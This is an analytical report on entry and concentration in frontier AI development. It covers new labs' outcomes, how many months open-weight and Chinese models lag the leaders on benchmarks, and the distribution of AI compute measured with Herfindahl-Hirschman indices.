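Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion in 2025. Its first product, Tinker, was a service for adapting other developers' open-weight models. In July 2026 it released Inkling, which Tunguz (2026) describes as a multimodal model with 975 billion parameters. Inkling's Apache 2.0 licence allows almost any use, including commercial use. Nvidia has supported the company with money and compute, as it later did Safe Superintelligence.

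Thinking Machines, which had well over ten times Mistral's seed funding, released Inkling 17 months after the company was announced. Inkling shows that a start-up founded in 2025 could still train and release a large general-purpose model, but it does not put the company at the frontier.

Two former DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI in 2024. It raised $2 billion in October 2025 in a round led by Nvidia, and promised large open-weight models as an American alternative to Chinese ones. It rents compute from SpaceX but has no notable model so far.

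Mirendil, the youngest of these companies apart from Discovery Loop, raised $200 million at its launch in June 2026 and another $1 billion in November. Google is an investor and its cloud supplier. In October, Mirendil said that one researcher working with AI agents had trained a model called Mirendil-Base from scratch in three and a half months. Rojas reports that the compute cost less than $10 million, including experiments, data processing and the agents' use of AI. The agents wrote more than 99 per cent of the code.

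If small teams can replace hundreds of engineers in this way, salaries and expertise will matter less as barriers to entry. But the result is hard to interpret without knowing how good the model is. Mirendil's research platform also runs Anthropic's and OpenAI's models alongside its own, so either company could make the work harder by restricting access. Automating the engineering also doesn't remove the cost of a large training run. Mirendil-Base cost less than one per cent of the $1.5 billion assumed for a frontier run.

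Jeff Dean, who was one of Google's most prominent engineers for more than two decades, started Discovery Loop in August 2026. The company is at an even earlier stage. It has raised a seed round but has no known model.

These companies all raised their money before anyone could tell whether their models would be good, so they are a fairer sample than a list of famous models. They also obtained compute from companies that might seem to have little reason to help newcomers. Google competes with Mirendil and supplied Safe Superintelligence, and SpaceX competes with Reflection. Nvidia's motives are easier to understand. Two of its largest customers, Google and Amazon, design their own AI chips and may need Nvidia less, so it has a good reason to help new customers get started. Compute is therefore easier for entrants to get than the argument from complementary assets suggests, at least for those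 with a billion dollars or a very well-known founder.

### Arcee's $20 million

Arcee, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, had neither. It began by adapting other developers' models. When it decided to build its own, it had $30 million in the bank, and it spent 65 to 70 per cent of its capital on the attempt, according to Dina's *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (2026).

Arcee says that its entire 2025 range of models cost about $20 million. Unlike DeepSeek's $5.6 million, that figure includes salaries, data and general operations as well as compute. The largest model, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion for each token. Training it therefore took about a third as much compute per token as training DeepSeek's V3.

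In September 2026, investors valued Arcee at more than $1 billion, and a source told Fortune that they had put in at least $150 million. The company's chief executive, Mark McQuade, says it is trying to catch up with GLM Flash, one of the smaller models from Z.ai, which is itself a follower. Arcee is good evidence that $20 million can pay for a large open-weight model, but not that it can pay for one close to the frontier.

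Arcee also illustrates the selection problem. McQuade said he had bet the company on the project. If the bet had failed, Arcee would have run out of money, and because it is small, few outsiders would have noticed. We don't know how many other companies made a similar bet and lost.

### Those that gave up

Four of the best-known companies that stopped trying to build frontier models were founded before 2023. They don't count as entrants here, but they are examples of how a developer can fail.

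Inflection, founded in 2022, was a serious contender. In March 2024, it announced a model that it said came close to GPT-4 with 40 per cent of the training compute. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses, and its new chief executive, Sean White, later said it was no longer trying to compete on next-generation models.

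Adept, founded in the same year, wanted to build AI agents that could use ordinary software. In June 2024, Amazon hired Adept's co-founder David Luan and some of the team, and licensed Adept's technology. Adept said that training its own foundation models would have required raising much more money, which would have distracted it from its agents.

Google made a similar deal with Character.AI that August, reportedly worth about $2.7 billion. It rehired the two former Google researchers who had founded the company in 2021 to offer chatbots that play characters. Character.AI said it would rely more on other developers' models, and its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, later blamed the cost of training frontier models, which even a very large start-up would struggle to finance.

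Aleph Alpha, a German company founded in 2019, was once Europe's best-known hope for a rival to OpenAI. In 2024, it moved from building large models to building software that helps companies and governments use AI, including other developers' models. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that a European language model alone was not enough of a business to justify the investment.

Three of the four explanations are about money, which supports the view that cost keeps newcomers out. But companies may have blamed the price of chips because that is less embarrassing than admitting that customers preferred ChatGPT. A company with a more popular product could also have raised more money. Inflection still had much of its $1.3 billion round unspent when Microsoft arrived, so it had not simply run out of cash.

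In the three American deals, the buyer hired staff and obtained a licence rather than acquiring the company. All three start-ups kept operating under their own names, so a count of companies still in business would not show that they had left the frontier.

Some companies founded after the start of 2023 have also pulled back. 01.AI, which the investor Kai-Fu Lee started in Beijing in 2023, released a well-regarded open-weight model within months. By early 2025, Lee had decided that only the largest technology companies could afford to keep training the biggest models, and 01.AI turned to smaller models and services for businesses. Baichuan, another Chinese start-up from 2023, narrowed its focus to medicine after its founder, Wang Xiaochuan, concluded that it had tried to do too much.

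Leaving these two out would make Chinese entry look easier than it was. Moonshot began in the same year and country, and is far better known abroad because it kept up.

### The count

The table covers 16 companies founded since the start of 2023 that set out to build general-purpose models or new methods to replace them. It leaves out Z.ai and MiniMax, which were founded earlier but first became competitive after 2023, because including older companies that succeeded would require including those that failed.

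A company counts as a follower in the table if it has released its own large general-purpose model and has kept training such models. A stricter test would require it to match the frontier of some months earlier, and Arcee would probably fail that test.

| Entrant | Founded | Outcome in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2023 | Follower; briefly at the frontier in 2025; part of SpaceX since February 2026 |
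| Moonshot AI | 2023 | Follower |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Follower |
| Mistral AI | 2023 | Follower; also sells compute |
| StepFun | 2023 | Follower, judging by its models from early 2026 |
| Arcee | 2023 | Follower, at a distance |
| 01.AI | 2023 | Specialised in business services |
| Baichuan | 2023 | Specialised in medicine |
| Reflection AI | 2024 | No notable model yet |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | No model yet |
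| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | Follower |
| Flapping Airplanes | 2025 | No model yet |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 2025 | No model yet |
| AMI | 2025–26 | No model yet |
| Mirendil | 2026 | No notable model yet |
| Discovery Loop | 2026 | No model yet |

None of the 16 entrants meets a strict definition of success, which is being at the frontier in late 2026. If having been there at some point is enough, xAI qualifies, and the success rate is 6 per cent. Seven entrants, or 44 per cent, meet a loose definition, which is being at least a follower. Only four of those seven (xAI, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Mistral) have models that clearly compete with the leaders' models of the past year or so, and counting only those four would make the rate 25 per cent.

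No company in the table is simply "absorbed". xAI comes closest, but Musk controlled both sides of the merger and SpaceX still trains Grok, so the merger has little in common with what happened to Inflection.

Recent founding dates lower the loose rate. Six of the eight companies founded in 2023 are followers, compared with one of the eight founded later. Five of the later companies are less than 18 months old, and it is too early to count them as failures, since Thinking Machines needed 17 months to release Inkling. Without those five, the loose rate rises to 7 out of 11, or 64 per cent, but the strict rate is at most 9 per cent, even if xAI's brief success counts.

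The success rate for 2023, however, is probably too high. People remember that year's companies mainly for their models, so the table is likely to be missing some that failed quietly. The companies of 2025 and 2026 are in the news for their funding, before anyone knows how they will turn out, and the table doesn't include all of them. It omits Recursive Superintelligence, another well-funded new laboratory, which Rojas mentions. The difference between six out of eight and one out of eight is therefore partly due to how companies become famous.

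It could also mean that entry has become harder. In 2023 a newcomer could attract attention with a small model that cost little to train, as Mistral did, but the minimal challenger's budget has grown about 19-fold since then. Reflection and Safe Superintelligence are the best test of this so far, because both have had billions of dollars and more time than Thinking Machines needed. Safe Superintelligence chose not to release early models, so the lack of a release is weak evidence that it has failed. The lack of a release is stronger evidence against Reflection, which made no such choice.

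Moving the 2023 cutoff back two years would bring in Anthropic, but also Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, which all gave up. The strict success rate among these prominent American start-ups of 2021 and 2022 is one in four, much better than for the companies founded since. Anthropic began with several of the people who had built GPT-3, and entry was much cheaper then.

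## How far behind the leaders the entrants are

Seven of the 16 entrants count as followers, but some are much closer to the leaders than others. A developer two months behind can compete for most of the leaders' customers, while one 18 months behind may attract only those who care mainly about price.

A follower's lag is the time between a leader first reaching a given score and the follower releasing a model that matches it. The estimate depends a good deal on how this is measured.

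### A worked example

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one number. That score is between those of OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 150.0 on August 7, 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 on November 18, 2025.

Moonshot is five, seven or more than eight months behind, depending on how the lag is calculated from the same three scores. The lag is 153 days counting from Gemini 3 Pro and 256 days counting from GPT-5. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth line through the scores. A straight line between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reaches Moonshot's score of 151.6 in late September, which gives a lag of about 208 days.

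The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for Kimi K2.6, 148.4 to 159.3, includes the score of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later. Epoch AI allows for this uncertainty by recalculating the scores many times from random samples of the test results. If the follower's model beats the leader's in at least 5 per cent of these samples, Epoch AI counts the follower as having caught up.

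### Recent estimates

By that lenient test, the best open-weight models were four months behind the leaders on average between January and May 2026. If Epoch AI instead required the follower's score to be higher than the leader's, the average would be six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points. Epoch AI found that the leaders' best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress, which is closer to the stricter estimate.

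Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had an even shorter lag of 93 days when Raschka measured it on December 3. That figure includes the 29 days that had passed since Moonshot released the weights on November 4, when the lag was 64 days.

The two sources differ partly because Epoch AI averages the lag over every day, while the 64-day figure measures Moonshot's lag at release, when it is smallest. Suppose a follower releases a model every four months, and each is two months behind when it comes out. Just before the next release, the follower is six months behind, so its average lag is four months.

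The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates a longer lag. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and found it about eight months behind the leaders (CAISI 2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports similar lags in particular fields, with six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

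| Source | What it measured | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, many tests | January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | April 2026 | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
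| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall | December 2026 | 3 months |

Open-weight developers and Chinese developers include older companies such as Alibaba and exclude xAI, so they are not the same group as the entrants. Epoch AI's scores give a rough idea of how far behind individual developers are. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, matched OpenAI's o3, which had come out 84 days earlier. DeepSeek's V3.2 was at least 229 days behind in December 2025. Meta, which is not an entrant, was at least 62 days behind with Muse Spark in April 2026.

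### Whether the lag is growing

In 2023, open-weight models were far behind. SemiAnalysis compared Meta's Llama 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on four tests, where Llama 2 averaged 39.9 and GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7. By December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 had almost matched GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 against 95.5 on a later set of tests.

Since then the evidence has been mixed. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were an average of three months behind the leaders between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months behind in early 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. User votes show a similar pattern. Tunguz (2026) describes open and closed models as roughly level for nearly a year after R1, until the closed ones pulled ahead again in 2026.

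The British government's AI Security Institute found that open models had moved closer to the leaders, The Decoder reports. It put them six to ten months behind at the start of 2025 and four to seven months behind in a later analysis. R1 was 130 days behind at its release, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

Chinese models' lag has averaged seven months since 2023 and ranged from 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Because the lag varies this much, a change of a month or two is weak evidence about the trend. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a wider range of 6 to 18 months for open models and describes the gap as stable.

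Forecasts have differed even more than the measurements. Dborin, in *Prediction*, discusses an extrapolation from a popular index that had an open-weight model reaching the frontier on December 3, 2026. That same day, Raschka found Kimi 93 days behind. By contrast, Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that "the truth may be that the gap is actually widening", a remark Epoch AI quoted in April 2026, before Kimi K3 came out. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

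A nine-month lag would be within the range since 2023. Tang's statement carries some weight because company heads seldom volunteer that they are losing ground, but the published measurements do not yet show a clear and lasting increase in the lag.

### The developers side by side

Artificial Analysis, a testing company, publishes the most widely used independent index and introduced version 5 on October 27 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The table shows the version 5 scores alongside the company's July results and scores from Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, which tests AI agents on tax work and covers more of the developers. A dash marks a missing score.

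| Developer | Index, July 17, 2026 | Index version 5, October 27, 2026 | Tax work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 (Claude Fable 5) | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 30.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| OpenAI | 59 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 57 (GPT-6 Astra) | 22.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Google | – | 50 (Gemini 4 Argon) | 38.3% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| Moonshot | 57 (Kimi K3) | 46 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 13.4% (Kimi K3) |
| xAI | 54 (Grok 4.5) | – | 22.3% (Grok 4.7) |
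| Meta | 51 (Muse Spark 1.1) | – | 22.6% (Muse Spark 1.3) |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 (V4.1 Flash) | 6.9% (V4 Pro) |
| Mistral | – | – | 0% (Mistral Large 3) |

The two index columns come from different sets of tests, so a lower number in October does not mean a worse model. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' version 4.3 in September and 57 on version 5. Mistral's score of zero is for a model older than Large 4.

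In July, Artificial Analysis found that the top three models came from three developers and scored within three points of one another. One of those developers was Moonshot, an entrant with far less money than the other two. In October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places. On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 (Voss, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*).

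The order below the top two changes quickly. In early September, Artificial Analysis ranked Meta third among developers, followed by xAI, Moonshot, Z.ai and Google. By late October, Google was third. The entrants do better on some tests than others. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the nine tests in version 5, beating every leader.

Thinking Machines is much further behind, at least with its small models. Its Inkling 2 Mini, released in November, scored 20, according to Artificial Analysis.

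### Familiar tests and private ones

Developers can tune their models to well-known tests, deliberately or because test questions end up in the training data. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much this could matter. V4 was about as good as models released two months earlier on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old, on CAISI's tests. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it did not pick them to make DeepSeek look bad.

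| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench, private (software engineering) | 78% | 60% | 44% |

CAISI combines the results with a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model i a level of capability θ and each task j a difficulty δ, and assumes that the probability of success is

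p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ))).

It then finds the values that best fit all the results and converts each model's capability into a score. An extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time.

*How far behind are open models?* reaches a similar conclusion from more models, with open ones four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Artificial Analysis' new index also suggests that open models lag further on private tests. In version 5, private tests or hidden answers account for 60 per cent of the index, and the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. But version 5 also added a demanding test of scientific research, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 63, so some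 of the increase may be due to harder tests.

The leaders do not always beat entrants on private tests. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came second on AA-Briefcase, a private test of office work with thousands of complex files. It scored 1,543, behind Claude Fable 5 at 1,574 and ahead of OpenAI's best model. If tuning to public tests fully explained Moonshot's short lag, Kimi K3 should have done much worse.

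### Long tasks and unreleased models

The day after Kimi K3 came out, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best American models in a test of website coding. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi behind the best American models in a simulated cyberattack. The two government institutes asked models to attack a company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi finished the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two strongest American models.

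A difference in reliability that may look unimportant on a test of single steps can become large on a long task, because one mistake can spoil everything that follows. A model that completes each step with 99 per cent reliability will finish a 32-step task 72 per cent of the time, but at 95 per cent reliability it will finish only 19 per cent of the time.

However, hacking may be an unusually weak area for Kimi, and the institutes turned off the American models' safeguards for the test. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the longest tasks that models can complete in half of their attempts, measured by how long a person would need. Using data from the research group METR, it estimates that open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. By that estimate, when the best closed model can handle a 12-hour task, the best open one can handle a task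 of about seven hours. Mozilla supports open-source software, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

All these measurements use public release dates. If a leader uses a model privately for three months before releasing it, a follower that seems to be four months behind is really seven months behind. Followers may hold models back too, but they have less reason to, since they are trying to attract attention and customers. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the correction should be.

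### Price and revenue

Scores also don't measure what a model costs. Mozilla found that an open model scored two points below Claude Fable 5 at 30 per cent of Claude's list price. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar quality and price, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven tests.

A model with a lower list price can cost more to run, because some models use many more tokens to do the same job. Axios reported that Kimi K3 cost 40 per cent less than Claude Opus 4.8, but it cost more than Opus to run on AA-Briefcase, where it took nearly an hour per task. The leaders also sell cheaper models, and a follower's discount is worth less if one of these is better at a similar price. In October, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 on version 5 of the index, well above Kimi K3.1 Pro, and cost $1.27 per task, against $10.04 for Claude Opus 5.5.

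Followers' revenue suggests that they are further behind commercially than technically. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earned about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, in line with Rhodium Group's estimates. The firms' income includes revenue from cloud services and advertising as well as from selling access to models, so start-ups such as Moonshot probably account for only part of that tenth.

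Low prices explain some of the difference. If the Chinese firms charged 30 per cent of the leaders' prices, a tenth of the revenue would correspond to a third of the paid use. Customers who download an open-weight model and run it themselves may pay the developer nothing, so revenue also understates use. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that American businesses already used Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use was hard to track. It attributed the models' popularity to low cost, the freedom to adapt them, and performance near the frontier.

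Followers influence the market more than their revenue suggests, and customers benefit. But revenue pays for the next training run, so a developer whose models are popular and free cannot easily use that popularity to catch up.

### What a six-month lag means

A six-month lag is good news for someone buying ordinary services, since a model as good as last spring's best can handle much routine work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive work. Goldstein and Salib can reasonably call the market open on these grounds.

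The same six months could keep a newcomer from reaching the frontier if the leaders' models speed up the leaders' own research. This is the intelligence feedback loop that worries Korinek and Vipra. Epoch AI's Anson Ho wrote in April that such gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. By October, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was doubling roughly every month, though their research may not be speeding up at anything like the same rate.

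Suppose leaders and followers both improve by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, and the followers are six months, or 7 points, behind. Suppose AI then doubles the leaders' pace to 28 points a year, while the followers' pace stays at 14.

| Time since the leaders sped up | Gap in points | Measured lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 7 | 6 months |
| 6 months | 14 | 6 months |
| 12 months | 21 | 9 months |
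| 24 months | 35 | 15 months |

For the first six months after the leaders speed up, the measured lag does not change, because the followers are still matching models built before then, but the gap in points doubles. A steady lag in late 2026 is therefore good evidence that no strong feedback loop was operating a year or two ago, but it cannot rule out one that began this summer. If the leaders keep their best models private, outsiders would notice a feedback loop even later.

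The example is too pessimistic because it assumes that followers gain nothing from AI in their own research. They can use their own models, and often the leaders' public ones, as Mirendil does. If everyone has similar assistants, followers speed up too, and their lag in months could shrink. The leaders' only remaining advantages would be the models they do not sell and the compute to run many more copies.

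People who agree that the lag is about six months can still disagree about whether the frontier is open to new developers. Some expect AI research to depend mainly on people and ideas, and think competition will keep the lag short. Others think the leaders' head start could grow because they expect AI systems to do most of the research. For them, the gap in points and the leaders' unreleased models matter more than the number of months.

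## How the concentration of AI compute has moved

If compute entrenches the leaders, AI compute should be growing more concentrated, either among the hyperscalers that own most of the chips or among the leading developers that use them.

Ownership and use of compute have to be counted separately. When SpaceX leases a data centre to Anthropic, for example, an entrant still owns the compute, but a leader now uses it.

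### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 63 per cent of the world's AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71 per cent in the last quarter of 2025.

Companies seldom disclose how many chips they buy, so Epoch AI works out who the buyers were from the chipmakers' sales. Nvidia regularly tells investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, and it is usually about half. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how researchers divide that half among the hyperscalers, using analysts' estimates and each company's capital spending. They also allow for discounts, because a hyperscaler that pays 5 to 10 per cent less than other customers gets about 3 to 6 per cent more chips than its share of Nvidia's revenue suggests.

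The increase of eight percentage points is real but modest, given how rough the method is. An earlier version of Epoch AI's analysis also had the share rising, but from about 60 per cent to two-thirds, so a revision can move the level by several points. The figures also count chips when the chipmaker records the sale, which can be months before anyone switches them on.

Google's own chips, called TPUs, make up a substantial part of the hyperscalers' share. They amount to about 3.7 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The five companies own about 64 per cent of the rest. Epoch AI warns that chips with the same peak speed can differ in memory and software stability, so a TPU may be more or less useful than its H100-equivalent rating implies.

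The hyperscalers' share may not keep rising. Nvidia said that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter to January 2026. Google had owned every TPU until then, but Epoch AI expects 10 to 20 per cent of those made in 2026 to go to Anthropic's data-centre project.

Newcomers have also become large owners of AI chips. CoreWeave, a company that rents out the chips, had 53,000 at the end of 2023 and about 520,000 two years later. That probably made it the world's sixth-largest owner, with about 4 per cent of the total. Most of the remaining compute belongs to smaller cloud companies, including some that build data centres for governments that want computing capacity in their own countries. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of this group.

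### China's share

Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and their share has been falling.

China's 5 per cent share excludes chips smuggled past American export controls. Epoch AI separately estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Since 5 per cent of the world total is about a million H100-equivalents, smuggled chips could raise China's true share to between 6.5 and 13 per cent. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count chips by the country they arrive in and find that about 10 per cent of compute since 2022 has gone to China, compared with 72 per cent to the United States.

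China's official share of AI compute has fallen, but with smuggled chips included, it is unclear whether the share rose or fell. None of these figures include the compute that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

### Who uses the chips

For use, Epoch AI covers five American developers. The table gives its estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent intervals for 2025.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Range for 2025 | Growth |
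|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 4.5-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 3.8-fold |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 5.7-fold |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 4.0-fold |
| xAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | 3.0-fold |
| Total | 1,466,000 | 6,127,000 | | 4.2-fold |

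The estimates differ a lot in quality. OpenAI has disclosed the power of the data centres it uses, and SpaceX has disclosed the chips in its own. The estimate for Anthropic is weaker because it relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. That figure implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, although Anthropic spent only 42 per cent as much on cloud compute that year. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or used cheaper chips.

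The estimate for Google DeepMind involves the most guesswork. Google had perhaps 3.4 million H100-equivalents in operation and has said that about half its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models use 35 per cent of the cloud half and 57 per cent of the other half, though nobody outside Google can check either percentage. That gives DeepMind 46 per cent of the total, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

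It is also unclear which chips to count toward each developer's total. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that the table leaves out, and including them could raise OpenAI's figure by as much as a quarter. Anthropic pays for the chips that Amazon and Google use to serve Claude, so its figure probably includes them.

Only OpenAI has a documented estimate for the end of 2023 (103,000), so the group as a whole has just one year of measurable change.

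### An index for five firms

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in a market. It runs from near 0 for a market with many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring gives large firms more weight. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, so a market with an HHI of 2,500 is as concentrated as one with four equal-sized firms. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

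The next table works out the index for the five developers as though they were the whole market. The squares come from unrounded shares.

| Developer | Share, 2024 | Squared | Share, 2025 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 26.3% | 693 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 28.6% | 821 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 14.3% | 203 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta | 16.9% | 286 | 16.3% | 264 |
| xAI | 13.8% | 192 | 10.0% | 101 |
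| HHI | | 2,195 | | 2,219 |

The concentration index for 2025 is about 2,220, the level that roughly 4.5 firms of equal size would produce. It differs by only 24 points from the year before, because Anthropic's gain in share of compute roughly offset the losses of xAI and DeepMind. That change is too small to be meaningful given the uncertainty in the estimates. If DeepMind's 2025 compute was at the top of its estimated range, the index would be about 2,450.

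The index is above the authorities' threshold for high concentration, as it would be for any five firms. The lowest possible score for five firms is 2,000, which occurs when they are all the same size.

The index also leaves out every firm but these five. If ten start-ups had each obtained 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, they would together have had more compute than Meta's laboratory, but the five-firm index would still be 2,220. Including them would lower it to about 1,660, roughly the value for six firms with equal compute.

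Epoch AI believes the five companies had the most compute, but says its selection also reflects how far its research has got and its greater familiarity with American companies. It has yet to add the leading Chinese developers, and xAI is the only entrant in the data.

### The five as a share of the world

Comparing the five developers with everyone else is a better way to tell whether newcomers are losing ground. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, assuming that chips enter service three months after they are sold. The five developers together used about 38 per cent of that.

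If installation takes six months instead, the world total falls to about 12 million, and the five would have used around 47 per cent of it. The longer delay also lowers the estimates for Google and Meta, which limits the rise in the share. In both cases, the best-equipped developers used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest went to uses such as choosing posts and advertisements, generating images and video, and running smaller developers' models.

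The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to You's estimate, so about 5.3 million H100-equivalents were probably operating a year earlier. The five used 27 per cent of those. Their share therefore rose by about 11 points over the year, while the index for the five barely changed.

The rise in the five's combined share is fairly certain, but its size is not. If DeepMind's compute in 2024 was at the top of its range, the five already had about 34 per cent that year. Epoch AI also estimates OpenAI's compute in two ways, from electrical power and from spending. OpenAI's share of world compute rose from 7 to 11 per cent by the power estimate, but only from about 9.5 to 10.3 per cent by the spending estimate. Even with the spending estimate, the five's combined share would have risen from 30 to 38 per cent.

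The HHI for the whole world nearly doubled, from about 170 to about 330, if we assume that everyone outside the five is too small to matter individually. Both numbers are very low because most compute is outside the five.

xAI had 3.8 per cent of the world's operating compute in both years. It tripled its fleet in 2025 and only kept pace with the world, while OpenAI and Anthropic pulled away. Few other entrants could afford to do even that.

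### Why other measures look more open

Akimitsu (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the public debate about competition in AI focuses on the least concentrated part of the industry. The paper applies the same index to every stage from minerals to models. The table compares three of its results with the figure for the five developers.

| What is counted | HHI | Number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
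| AI models released in 2025 | about 490 | 20 |
| Model usage on OpenRouter, July 2026 | 1,149 | 9 |
| Cloud revenue, 2025 | 1,410 | 7 |
| Compute used by five developers, end of 2025 | 2,220 | 4.5 |

Ownership of AI compute would fall near the middle of this table. Google's 25 per cent share adds 625 points to the index. Meta holds about 11 per cent, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together hold about 35 per cent, which brings the total to roughly 1,200. The hyperscalers' combined share has risen from 63 to 71 per cent since early 2024. If their relative sizes had stayed the same, that rise would have increased the index by about a quarter.

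Counting releases makes the field look most open because every model has the same weight. Mistral trained Large 4 on a cluster equivalent to about 9,500 H100s, while OpenAI had access to the equivalent of 1.7 million. If these two companies were the whole market and each released five models in a year, the market would score 5,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by releases and about 9,890 by compute. Release counts also give more weight to developers who publish many small models to attract attention, and they exclude models that leaders keep for internal use.

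Many companies are releasing notable models, but most of them are in China or the United States. Chinese organisations produced 48 per cent of the 164 notable models released in 2025, and American ones produced 41 per cent. The concentration index by country rose from 2,977 in 2023 to about 4,000 in 2025, while the index for individual developers stayed near 500.

Usage is a more meaningful measure, but this figure comes from a single service, OpenRouter, which lets software developers send requests to many companies' models through one account. Its customers have chosen to make switching easy, so they are likely to use several providers. The largest provider had 19 per cent of usage there, and Chinese open-weight models together had about 66 per cent. Yet China's leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. Most people who use ChatGPT or Claude go directly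 to the developer, so OpenRouter's data does not include their usage. Akimitsu also warns that the figure is not a census.

The cloud figure, by contrast, covers all cloud computing, including ordinary websites and databases, so it is weak evidence about AI chips in particular.

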